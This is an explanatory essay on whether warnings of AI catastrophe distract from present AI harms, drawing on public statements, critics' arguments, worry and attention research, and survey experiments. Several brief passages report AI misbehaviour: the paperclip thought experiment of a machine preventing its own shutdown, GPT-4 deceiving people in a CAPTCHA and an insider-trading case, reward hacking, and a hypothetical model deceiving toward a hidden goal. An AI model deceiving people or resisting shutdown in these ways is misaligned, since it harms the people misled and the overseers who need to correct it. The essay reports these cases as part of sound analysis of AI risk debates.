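# Does talk of AI catastrophe crowd out attention to present AI harms?

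## Where the dispute came from and what its terms mean

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) crowds out attention to the harms AI systems already cause, so that those harms get less attention than they otherwise would. It gained ground in 2023, when well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies warned that the technology might end human life. Researchers, journal editors and campaigners replied that the warnings drew money, lawmaking and public concern away from discrimination, job loss and deepfakes. Whether crowding out happens is a factual question, separate from whether the warnings are true.

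Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as when police arrest an innocent man because face-recognition software matched his photograph to a suspect's. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, whether by misuse, by accident or because people lose control of it. An example of misuse would be a group using an AI model to help it design and release a deadly virus.

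Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. A virus that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent machine, one that outperforms people at nearly everything, the single goal of making paperclips. The machine can make more of them if nobody can switch it off and if it can turn everything within reach, including human bodies, into raw material. It could therefore kill people without malice, because its goal doesn't take them into account.

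### From the pause letter to the replies

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they also asked about propaganda and job automation. Their proposals included watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, the systems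 that produce a chatbot's text. Bender soon became a prominent critic of catastrophe talk.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies many of today's AI products, confirmed on 1 May that he had left Google after working there part-time for a decade. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to the CNN story in KERO's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports two different kinds of worry: that scientists might expand AI before they were sure they could control it, and that the technology could create convincing hoaxes.

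On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build the most capable models. The statement mentioned no effect of AI other than extinction, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel. It also noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

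Critics had begun replying before the statement. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former AI researcher at Google, answered Hinton within days. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against presenting science fiction as science and pointed out that experts had been describing existing risks for years. In June Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the science-fiction story distracted from tractable problems that people could start on immediately. Late that month *Nature* told readers in an editorial headline to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, took up the argument in October. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, did so in November, the month of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

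### What the critics object to

These people agree on little beyond the conclusion. Whittaker thinks the catastrophe is fanciful. She said in a Berlin keynote that there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be", as Meyer (2023) reported for Fortune in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender, a linguist, go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that language models don't understand the text they produce, and that company laboratories publish junk science that "AI doomers" then cite. They want people to focus instead on wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and scheduling and management software used to cheat workers out of wages.

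Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan doubted the urgency of the danger without calling it a fantasy in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and noted that a pandemic was still under way and that Russia's war had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. They also argued that the company heads who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres if they really believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

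Other critics, including Whittaker, care most about who is doing the talking. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said the main danger comes from the corporations that control AI. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, complained in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that AI is discussed far from the places where people encounter it. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker said that most people in the industry need not worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a bank loan, and that they have a financial interest in which risks get attention. *Nature*'s editors suspected the same interest, arguing that the image of an all-powerful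 machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Clegg's argument sounds almost identical to Buolamwini's. She said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislative attention, and he said that speculative, somewhat futuristic predictions could crowd out nearer challenges. But Clegg spoke for Meta, which builds large models and would have been subject to rules aimed at the most capable ones. He may still be right, but his agreement with Buolamwini is weak evidence that they shared a goal. The investor Marc Andreessen is a more extreme case. He called the fear of catastrophe unscientific, as Meyer notes, and was equally dismissive of worries about bias and hate speech, since he wanted everyone to build AI as fast as they could.

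In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a direct reply to *Nature*'s editors, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the larger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price offers that as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for the whole species. On this reasoning, anyone who wants to set extinction aside must be close to certain that it will not happen, and *Nature*'s editors had not shown that level of certainty.

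Price answers Whittaker well here, but he answers Buolamwini less well, because a risk can deserve attention and still take it from somebody else. He does say that time and money are finite, and he recommends working on both kinds of risk together. The safety researchers Brauner and Chan made the same recommendation in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). The critics dispute whether attention divides that easily.

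### Two research communities

The dispute comes from two groups of researchers who seldom work together. AI safety grew out of the writings of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people, and its central problem is how to keep such machines under control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's technical programme to a 2016 paper that set out five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

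AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers examine systems already in use and ask whether they are fair, who is accountable for them and whether the people affected can find out how they work. If a hiring model turned down qualified women, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would look at the past discrimination in the data and at the employer who chose to automate the decision. The two fields overlap in that both study how opaque models work.

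Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between camps. The divide is real but partial, since 51% of those authors had a mixed record across their papers. The two fields produced similar numbers of papers at these conferences, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that safety has taken over the research agenda, though paper counts cannot show how many ethics papers would exist without the safety field.

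Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, so his reading of the literature is not neutral. His best example of the safety side's restraint is Hinton, who ranks the replacement of humans by digital intelligence above bias and discrimination as a threat, yet says in the same sentence that people must confront bias urgently. A less flattering explanation for this restraint may be that the safety camp already gets plenty of attention and so has no reason to complain.

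### Why "future against present" is a poor dividing line

Writers on both sides often describe the dispute as one between long-term and near-term risks. Häggström wants to drop those terms because some leading experts expect AI that could rival humanity within the decade, which makes "long-term" an odd label. He notes that estimates of the time until such AI tended to run to decades as late as 2021, but by 2024 many had fallen to single-digit years.

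The two camps disagree over how much anyone can know about a risk, and neither cares much about when it would happen. Most people who study extinction from AI would work on something else if they thought the danger was centuries away. The critics also accept some dangers that have not yet happened, such as nuclear war, which Lazar, Howard and Narayanan put on their own list of urgent threats. A grounded risk has a record of cases that investigators can count and victims they can interview, while a speculative risk rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built. "Grounded" and "speculative" describe the two camps' concerns better than "present" and "future" do, partly because a risk can move from one category to the other as evidence comes in.

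The fear that an AI system would manipulate and deceive people to get what it needed began as an argument about future machines, but by 2024 Häggström could cite two much-discussed cases in which GPT-4 showed signs of this skill. One involved a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out, and the other involved insider trading. He calls both cases isolated and relatively harmless. He worries that a larger model might learn to deceive systematically in pursuit of a hidden goal, which goes well beyond anything the two cases showed.

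A critic could argue, with some justification, that such cases belong with present harms, because a system that misleads someone today is already doing harm and there is an identifiable firm to hold responsible.

Kasirzadeh blurs the line from the opposite direction. Existential risk is usually pictured as an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, which she calls decisive risk. She also describes an accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, fabricated news could erode trust in elections while automated surveillance erodes trust in government and job losses strain the economy, with each failure making the others worse. If she is right, some present harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe, and work on misinformation is also work on existential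 risk. But her hypothesis is speculative too. It depends on thresholds beyond which damage becomes irreversible, and she leaves it to others to locate them.

### The argument since 2025

Newer versions of the distraction argument concede more and make a narrower objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper published in or after August 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to how longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today, calculate those risks. Longtermists multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who might otherwise live. One per cent of a trillion future lives is ten billion, more than the population of the Earth, so the result outweighs any concern limited to people now alive. Müller and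 Spielkamp object that the probabilities are personal judgements collected from surveys, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss, and that a larger number cannot cancel a violation of someone's rights. They add that worrying about extinction is comfortable for AI companies because it threatens no one's profits in the near term.

The objection applies to longtermism and to safety research that depends on it. It does little to weaken Price's case, which depends only on the eight billion people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp also suggest a path to civilisational collapse, similar to Kasirzadeh's, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate against larger threats. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is hard to model, but admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

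Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, loose definitions of AI that sometimes depended on machine consciousness, and hardly any interest in the companies and infrastructure such a future would require. They want regulators to look at how institutions embed AI today instead of at the worst imaginable outcome. Their conclusions are limited because they ran their search in September 2024 and left out the preprints, books and blogs where, they acknowledge, most of this debate takes place. They also assert that the speculation harms efforts to regulate existing AI, but a review of scholarship on extinction cannot establish that without evidence about what voters, funders and legislators did.

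## How attention to catastrophe could displace present harms

The critics of 2023 made their case mostly in editorials and interviews, and seldom explained how talk of extinction would take anything away from work on bias or deepfakes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case as a formal argument to test each premise, but does not claim that any one critic holds all of it. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the test comes partly from one side of the dispute.

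### The argument premise by premise

On their reconstruction, the critics start by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that does not yet exist.

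The critics' second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Together, the two premises imply that the talk does distract from those harms.

This version requires critics to show more than they need to, because it asserts all four effects together when any one of them might be enough. If legislators dropped a bill on hiring software to make time for one on rogue AI, that would be displacement whether or not investors had also become more excited. It also leaves out research funding, which several critics care about.

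Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect: whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. The critics' argument works only if all three answers are yes.

Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report that Swoboda and colleagues cite. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed people who feared that AI was moving too fast. They add that more investment could pay for work on current problems as well as future ones. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from talk of extinction, as *Nature*'s editors suspected.

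Swoboda and colleagues' reply about executives is weaker. They accept that company heads are prominent in AI policy, but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They think executives owe their prominence to money and existing power, as executives in the tobacco and energy industries did. But tobacco companies, as Swoboda and colleagues note, played down the dangers of their product, whereas the AI company heads who signed the statement drew attention to the dangers of theirs. The tobacco comparison therefore can't show whether this unusual admission won them extra access to ministers. The list of signatories can't show this either, because it doesn't record who met ministers.

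The evidence on how companies frame the debate consists of two episodes. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Pichai was responding to a scandal, so his statement is weak evidence of which risks Google's executives raise when they choose the subject. The OpenAI accusation is also weak evidence, because a company can silence its employees while talking in public about distant dangers. To settle the point, someone would have to count the themes in company speeches, blog posts and testimony. Swoboda and colleagues make a good argument that frightening people would be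 a risky strategy for a company, since alarmed legislators might regulate its current products as well. They also concede that companies could cause some distraction if they spoke only about abstract future systems and played down the harms of existing ones.

Their evidence about politicians is better because it concerns what politicians did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. However, legislators had already debated and passed the bill Newsom vetoed, and the critics worry about the time spent on that debate. The few deepfake bills he signed also don't show how many bills on other present harms stalled.

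Swoboda and colleagues also reject the inference from the four effects to distraction. They argue that more attention to one subject does not always mean equally less for another, and they cite Grunewald's 2023 data on Google searches as suggestive evidence. They still allow for some trade-offs. For example, developers who worry about discrimination might work on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while developers who worry about losing control of AI might consider that work useless. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That is a fair description of the evidence critics have offered, but support may be lacking because nobody has studied the question properly.

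### A limited supply of attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue from scarcity in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, so their case doesn't depend on any of the four effects. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions. Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so the doubt about Nick Clegg's motives applies to him as well.

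They also think that attention to extinction can detract from work on known harms, but not the reverse. The prospect of extinction is so severe in theory that it can distort public understanding, research funding and regulation, whereas work on known harms may help to prevent a later catastrophe. For instance, teaching people to recognise manipulation by scammers who use AI would partly prepare them for a superintelligent system that tried to manipulate them.

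Fear of catastrophe could also lead to rules that make present harms harder to address, even if legislators had unlimited time. A government that feared AI systems escaping human control might restrict the open release of models, which allows outsiders to download and study them. Richards and colleagues warn that such restrictions could hamper efforts to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

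Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they grant that alarm about rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, although they worry that it could backfire. But their word "necessarily" is too strong. If attention is finite, a new subject must displace something, though not always a present harm from AI. They themselves list climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the matters that could lose out. When a front-page story about AI extinction replaces one about migration, victims of biased software lose no coverage. They may even gain some if the editor sees that readers want AI stories and commissions another on face recognition.

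How much attention present harms lose depends on how easily editors, legislators and funders can move time or money to AI from other subjects. A newspaper can expand its AI coverage by cutting sport, but a technology desk with two reporters may have to drop its investigation of hiring software to cover a speech about extinction. A legislature with room for one AI bill in a session, or a foundation with a fixed AI budget, faces the same constraint. A surge of interest could therefore increase a newspaper's total coverage of present harms even if its technology desk covers them less.

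Attention goes to people as well as subjects. Broadcasters who invite a safety researcher to discuss extinction may ask the same person about other AI stories too. Researchers on discrimination would then lose influence even if total airtime for AI grew. But coverage of extinction could also draw attention to present harms, since producers might invite a critic and give her a chance to describe wrongful arrests.

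### Disagreement about the risk itself

Much of the dispute over whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is about whether catastrophe is a serious risk. People seldom complain that one serious problem distracts from another. A cancer charity doesn't usually ask newspapers to stop writing about heart disease, but it might well object to a campaign about an illness its doctors thought imaginary. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and compare the demand to prioritise it with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could end human life, because the probability is low and other problems are more pressing.

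Price considers a similar objection, that a rule of taking unlikely disasters seriously would forbid almost anything if someone described a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He also draws a comparison with emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one does so much harm. Price's recommendation differs from that of Richards and colleagues because he disagrees with them about how likely the disaster is.

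Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI and moves three of them from present harms to catastrophic risk. The move is wasteful if the risk is fanciful and sensible if it is a real danger that the committee had neglected, but it crowds out three hearings on present harms either way. Calling the move a "distraction" also implies that catastrophic risk deserved those hearings less, and measuring attention cannot show whether that is true.

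### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists were studying this kind of competition long before the dispute about AI. The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with introducing the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991. It means that people tend to worry less about one risk as they worry more about another. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber 2006) argues that people take precautions when a danger alarms them, and that statistics about distant dangers seldom alarm them. Weber also cautioned that campaigners who raised concern about global warming might lower concern about other risks. Buolamwini and other critics fear a similar effect from campaigns about human extinction from AI.

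A study of farmers in Argentina gives the idea some support. Researchers asked the farmers how much they worried about political, economic and weather risks, then showed them a forecast of a rain shortage the following spring. Grist (2010) reported that the farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about political instability, although the political situation had not changed. Grist mentions no comparison group of farmers who saw no forecast, and without one it is hard to be sure the forecast caused the drop in political worry.

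The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test because it added a sudden new threat while older ones continued. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) presented early results from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The project covered six cities in the United States, Italy and China (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*). The researchers measured worry through self-reports, and attention through self-reports, tweets and news. As COVID-19 took up more attention and caused more worry, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

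In the early results, which tracked some of the same people over time, those who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. Terrorism showed a similar pattern of less attention and more worry. But attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to the virus, presumably because lockdowns threatened people's jobs. Respondents saw some similarity between COVID-19 and climate change, but this did not fully explain why worry about the two rose together.

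British data point the same way. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not shift significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future for 55% of respondents, and COVID-19 was for 33%.

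Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million UK tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months, while opinions about the seriousness of climate change barely changed. The survey of those opinions is limited because it asked what people believed, not how anxious they felt. School strikes, Australian wildfires and Extinction Rebellion protests in the fourteen months between its two rounds may also have offset a drop in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues think such distant events are unlikely to have mattered as much as a virus that was disrupting everyone's life. They suggest instead that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, which may not have been true when earlier researchers found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about it.

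Other studies also found that attention to climate change fell. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020, and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, which it describes as consistent with a finite pool of worry. However, people can stop tweeting about a danger that still frightens them, so a fall in tweets shows less attention but not necessarily less worry.

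*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) used word lists to score the emotions in nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022. The tweets expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges, even after allowing for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. This relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. The finding doesn't overturn the survey results, because people may express less fear in public than they would admit to in a survey, but worry about an existing problem could still drop temporarily when another threat is new.

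The evidence that attention is limited is much stronger than the evidence that worry is limited. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI catastrophe did not lower people's concern about AI's immediate harms. A critic of catastrophe talk could therefore accept that result and still suspect that newspapers and legislators had shifted their attention away from those harms.

### Competition on the public agenda

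Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that a new issue can join a country's public agenda only at the expense of others. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters added more news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues on the agenda. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

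Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, the problems that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991. The data were weekly counts of stories in *The New York Times* and on three television networks, together with polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. The model can be written as:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

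ΔP is the weekly change in the share of people who name a given issue, such as the deficit. For the previous week, P is the share of people concerned about that issue and M is the amount of coverage it received, while Q and N are the same measures for a rival issue. The sums run over all the rivals. News about the deficit can therefore shift people's concern from the war to the deficit, and war news can shift it back. The numbers b and c measure how strong each effect is.

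The deficit and the war competed as Zhu expected. Deficit news drew people away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as the military build-up intensified. But coverage of either issue increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about the damage each might do to the economy.

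Zhu called competition the predominant pattern because four of the six relationships between issues ran in the predicted direction, but only two of those four were statistically significant. Zhu also had only 16 polls for 48 weeks and filled the gaps by assuming steady change between polls, so most of the weekly opinion figures are estimates. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of poll answers, and national totals can't show whether any individual switched from one worry to another.

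The recession is still a useful comparison for AI. A journalist writing about a future system that deceives its operators can easily mention today's deepfakes, just as reporters on the war mentioned the economy. Zhu also cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Related subjects seem more likely to draw attention to each other than unrelated ones, such as a virus and the climate. Whether present harms and catastrophic risk are related enough for this probably depends on how journalists and campaigners present them, and the two research communities' habit of working apart makes it less likely.

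### Share, level and counterfactual

Both sides can have accurate figures and still disagree about crowding out, because one may measure the share of AI attention that goes to present harms and the other the total attention those harms receive. But whether crowding out has occurred depends on how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

Suppose a country's newspapers print 100 stories about AI in a year, 90 on present harms and 10 on catastrophic risk. After a year of warnings about extinction, they print 180, with 126 on present harms and 54 on catastrophic risk. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the number has risen by 36. A critic could cite the smaller share as proof of distraction, and a defender could cite the larger number as proof of the opposite.

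Neither has proved anything yet, because interest in AI might have grown without the warnings, perhaps after the release of a popular chatbot. Suppose the newspapers would have printed 150 AI stories without the warnings, split in the same proportions as before. Then 135 stories would have covered present harms, nine more than actually did.

| | All AI stories | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
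|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After the warnings | 180 | 54 | 126 |
| Same year without the warnings | 150 | 15 | 135 |

The warnings crowded out nine stories on present harms, even though coverage of those harms grew. Catastrophe received 39 more stories than it would have without the warnings. Nine of these replaced stories on present harms, and the other 30 replaced stories on subjects outside AI.

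The answer depends heavily on how many stories would have run in total without the warnings, which nobody can observe. If the total would have been only 130, present harms would have had 117 stories, and the warnings would have added nine. If it would have been 140, the effect would be zero. To estimate the effect, a researcher needs a comparison, such as a similar country that heard fewer warnings, or an experiment that shows the warnings to some people and not to others.

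### Four measures for judging a law

Laws have to be measured differently, because a legislature can write at length about a problem without doing anything to solve it. To compare how much a law does about present harms and about catastrophic risks, it helps to look at how much text it devotes to each, whether those provisions are binding, when they start to apply and how they are enforced. These measures can show that a law does less about present harms, but not why. A critic who blames warnings of catastrophe would also need evidence of what legislators would have passed without them, which might come from earlier drafts or records of the negotiations.

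Text is the easiest evidence of attention to measure, since anyone can count the articles or pages on discrimination and on dangerous models. It is also the easiest to misread, because length can be a poor guide to importance. A ban on a harmful practice may take one sentence, while a duty to file reports may take ten pages. Some provisions, such as a duty to report serious incidents, address both present harms and catastrophic risks, and researchers should count these separately.

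How much a policy binds companies depends on whether they must comply or officials merely encourage them to, and on which companies it covers. A requirement to test hiring software for bias protects few applicants if most employers are exempt.

Companies have to comply with a law only from its date of application, which can fall years after the law enters into force. Before companies have to comply, the law does not help people whom a biased system turns down. A fair comparison would include later postponements, because legislators can delay one set of duties without delaying another.

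Enforcement covers who can investigate, what penalties they can impose, whether they have the staff to do so, and whether an injured person can sue. A law could have forty pages on discrimination in hiring and ten on dangerous models. The hiring rules could be binding but start in three years, with no agency able to fine violators, while the rules on dangerous models could also be binding but start at once, with a funded regulator that can impose large fines. Present harms would take up 80% of the text, but a job applicant would get nothing from the law for the first three years. After that, no regulator could enforce her rights, so she would have to sue, if the law allowed it.

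## Experiments on whether extinction warnings lower concern about bias and jobs

Researchers can measure how warnings of catastrophe affect individual opinion by showing them to randomly chosen people and comparing their concern about present harms with that of people who saw none. Only one published project appears to have tested this directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants and found no consistent sign of crowding out, although one result points towards it.

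### What participants read and rated

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one study.

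Each study had four main groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect participants' answers.

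Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The analysis rests on three questions:

- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause the outcome or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is the outcome within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would the outcome be if it happened?

Study 1 asked only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, since someone who calls AI highly capable of causing discrimination could mean that discrimination will happen often or that it will be severe. Study 2 therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately, and Study 3 asked all three questions. Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

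Before collecting the data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, including that extinction headlines would distract people from present harms. Registration prevents researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing the results, but some predictions can still come true by chance. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four tests would still come out significant on average. They therefore report each raw P value alongside one adjusted upward for the number of tests.

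### What the extinction headlines changed

The table gives the average change in each rating among people who read the extinction headlines. A P value shown as 0.00 is below 0.005.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Raw P | Adjusted P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
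| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
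| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing existential harm, and this result held after the adjustment in both studies that used the five-point scale. Without this change in opinion, the experiments would be a poor test of distraction, because a warning that nobody absorbed could hardly displace concern about other harms.

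Six of the seven changes in the ratings of present harms are increases, but only one is statistically significant after the adjustment. It comes from Study 1, where people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. This is the opposite of crowding out, and it is nearly two-thirds as large as the headlines' effect on ratings of existential risk. Study 3 repeated the question on the same scale and found a smaller increase, with an adjusted P value of 0.22.

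### The fall in Study 2

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where participants who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but the evidence is nearly as strong as for a result just below it, and the raw value is below 0.005. Adjustment reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, which is the more serious error for a paper whose main conclusion is the absence of an effect.

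The fall could mean that people used the rating scale differently, or that discrimination came to seem less serious to them beside extinction, as the critics fear. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might rate biased hiring software 7 instead of 8 because she now reserves the top of the scale for something worse, even if she thinks as badly of discrimination as before. The rating can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same study, the rated likelihood of present harms rose weakly, by 0.36 points, so a person who considers both severity and likelihood might have ended up about as concerned as she began.

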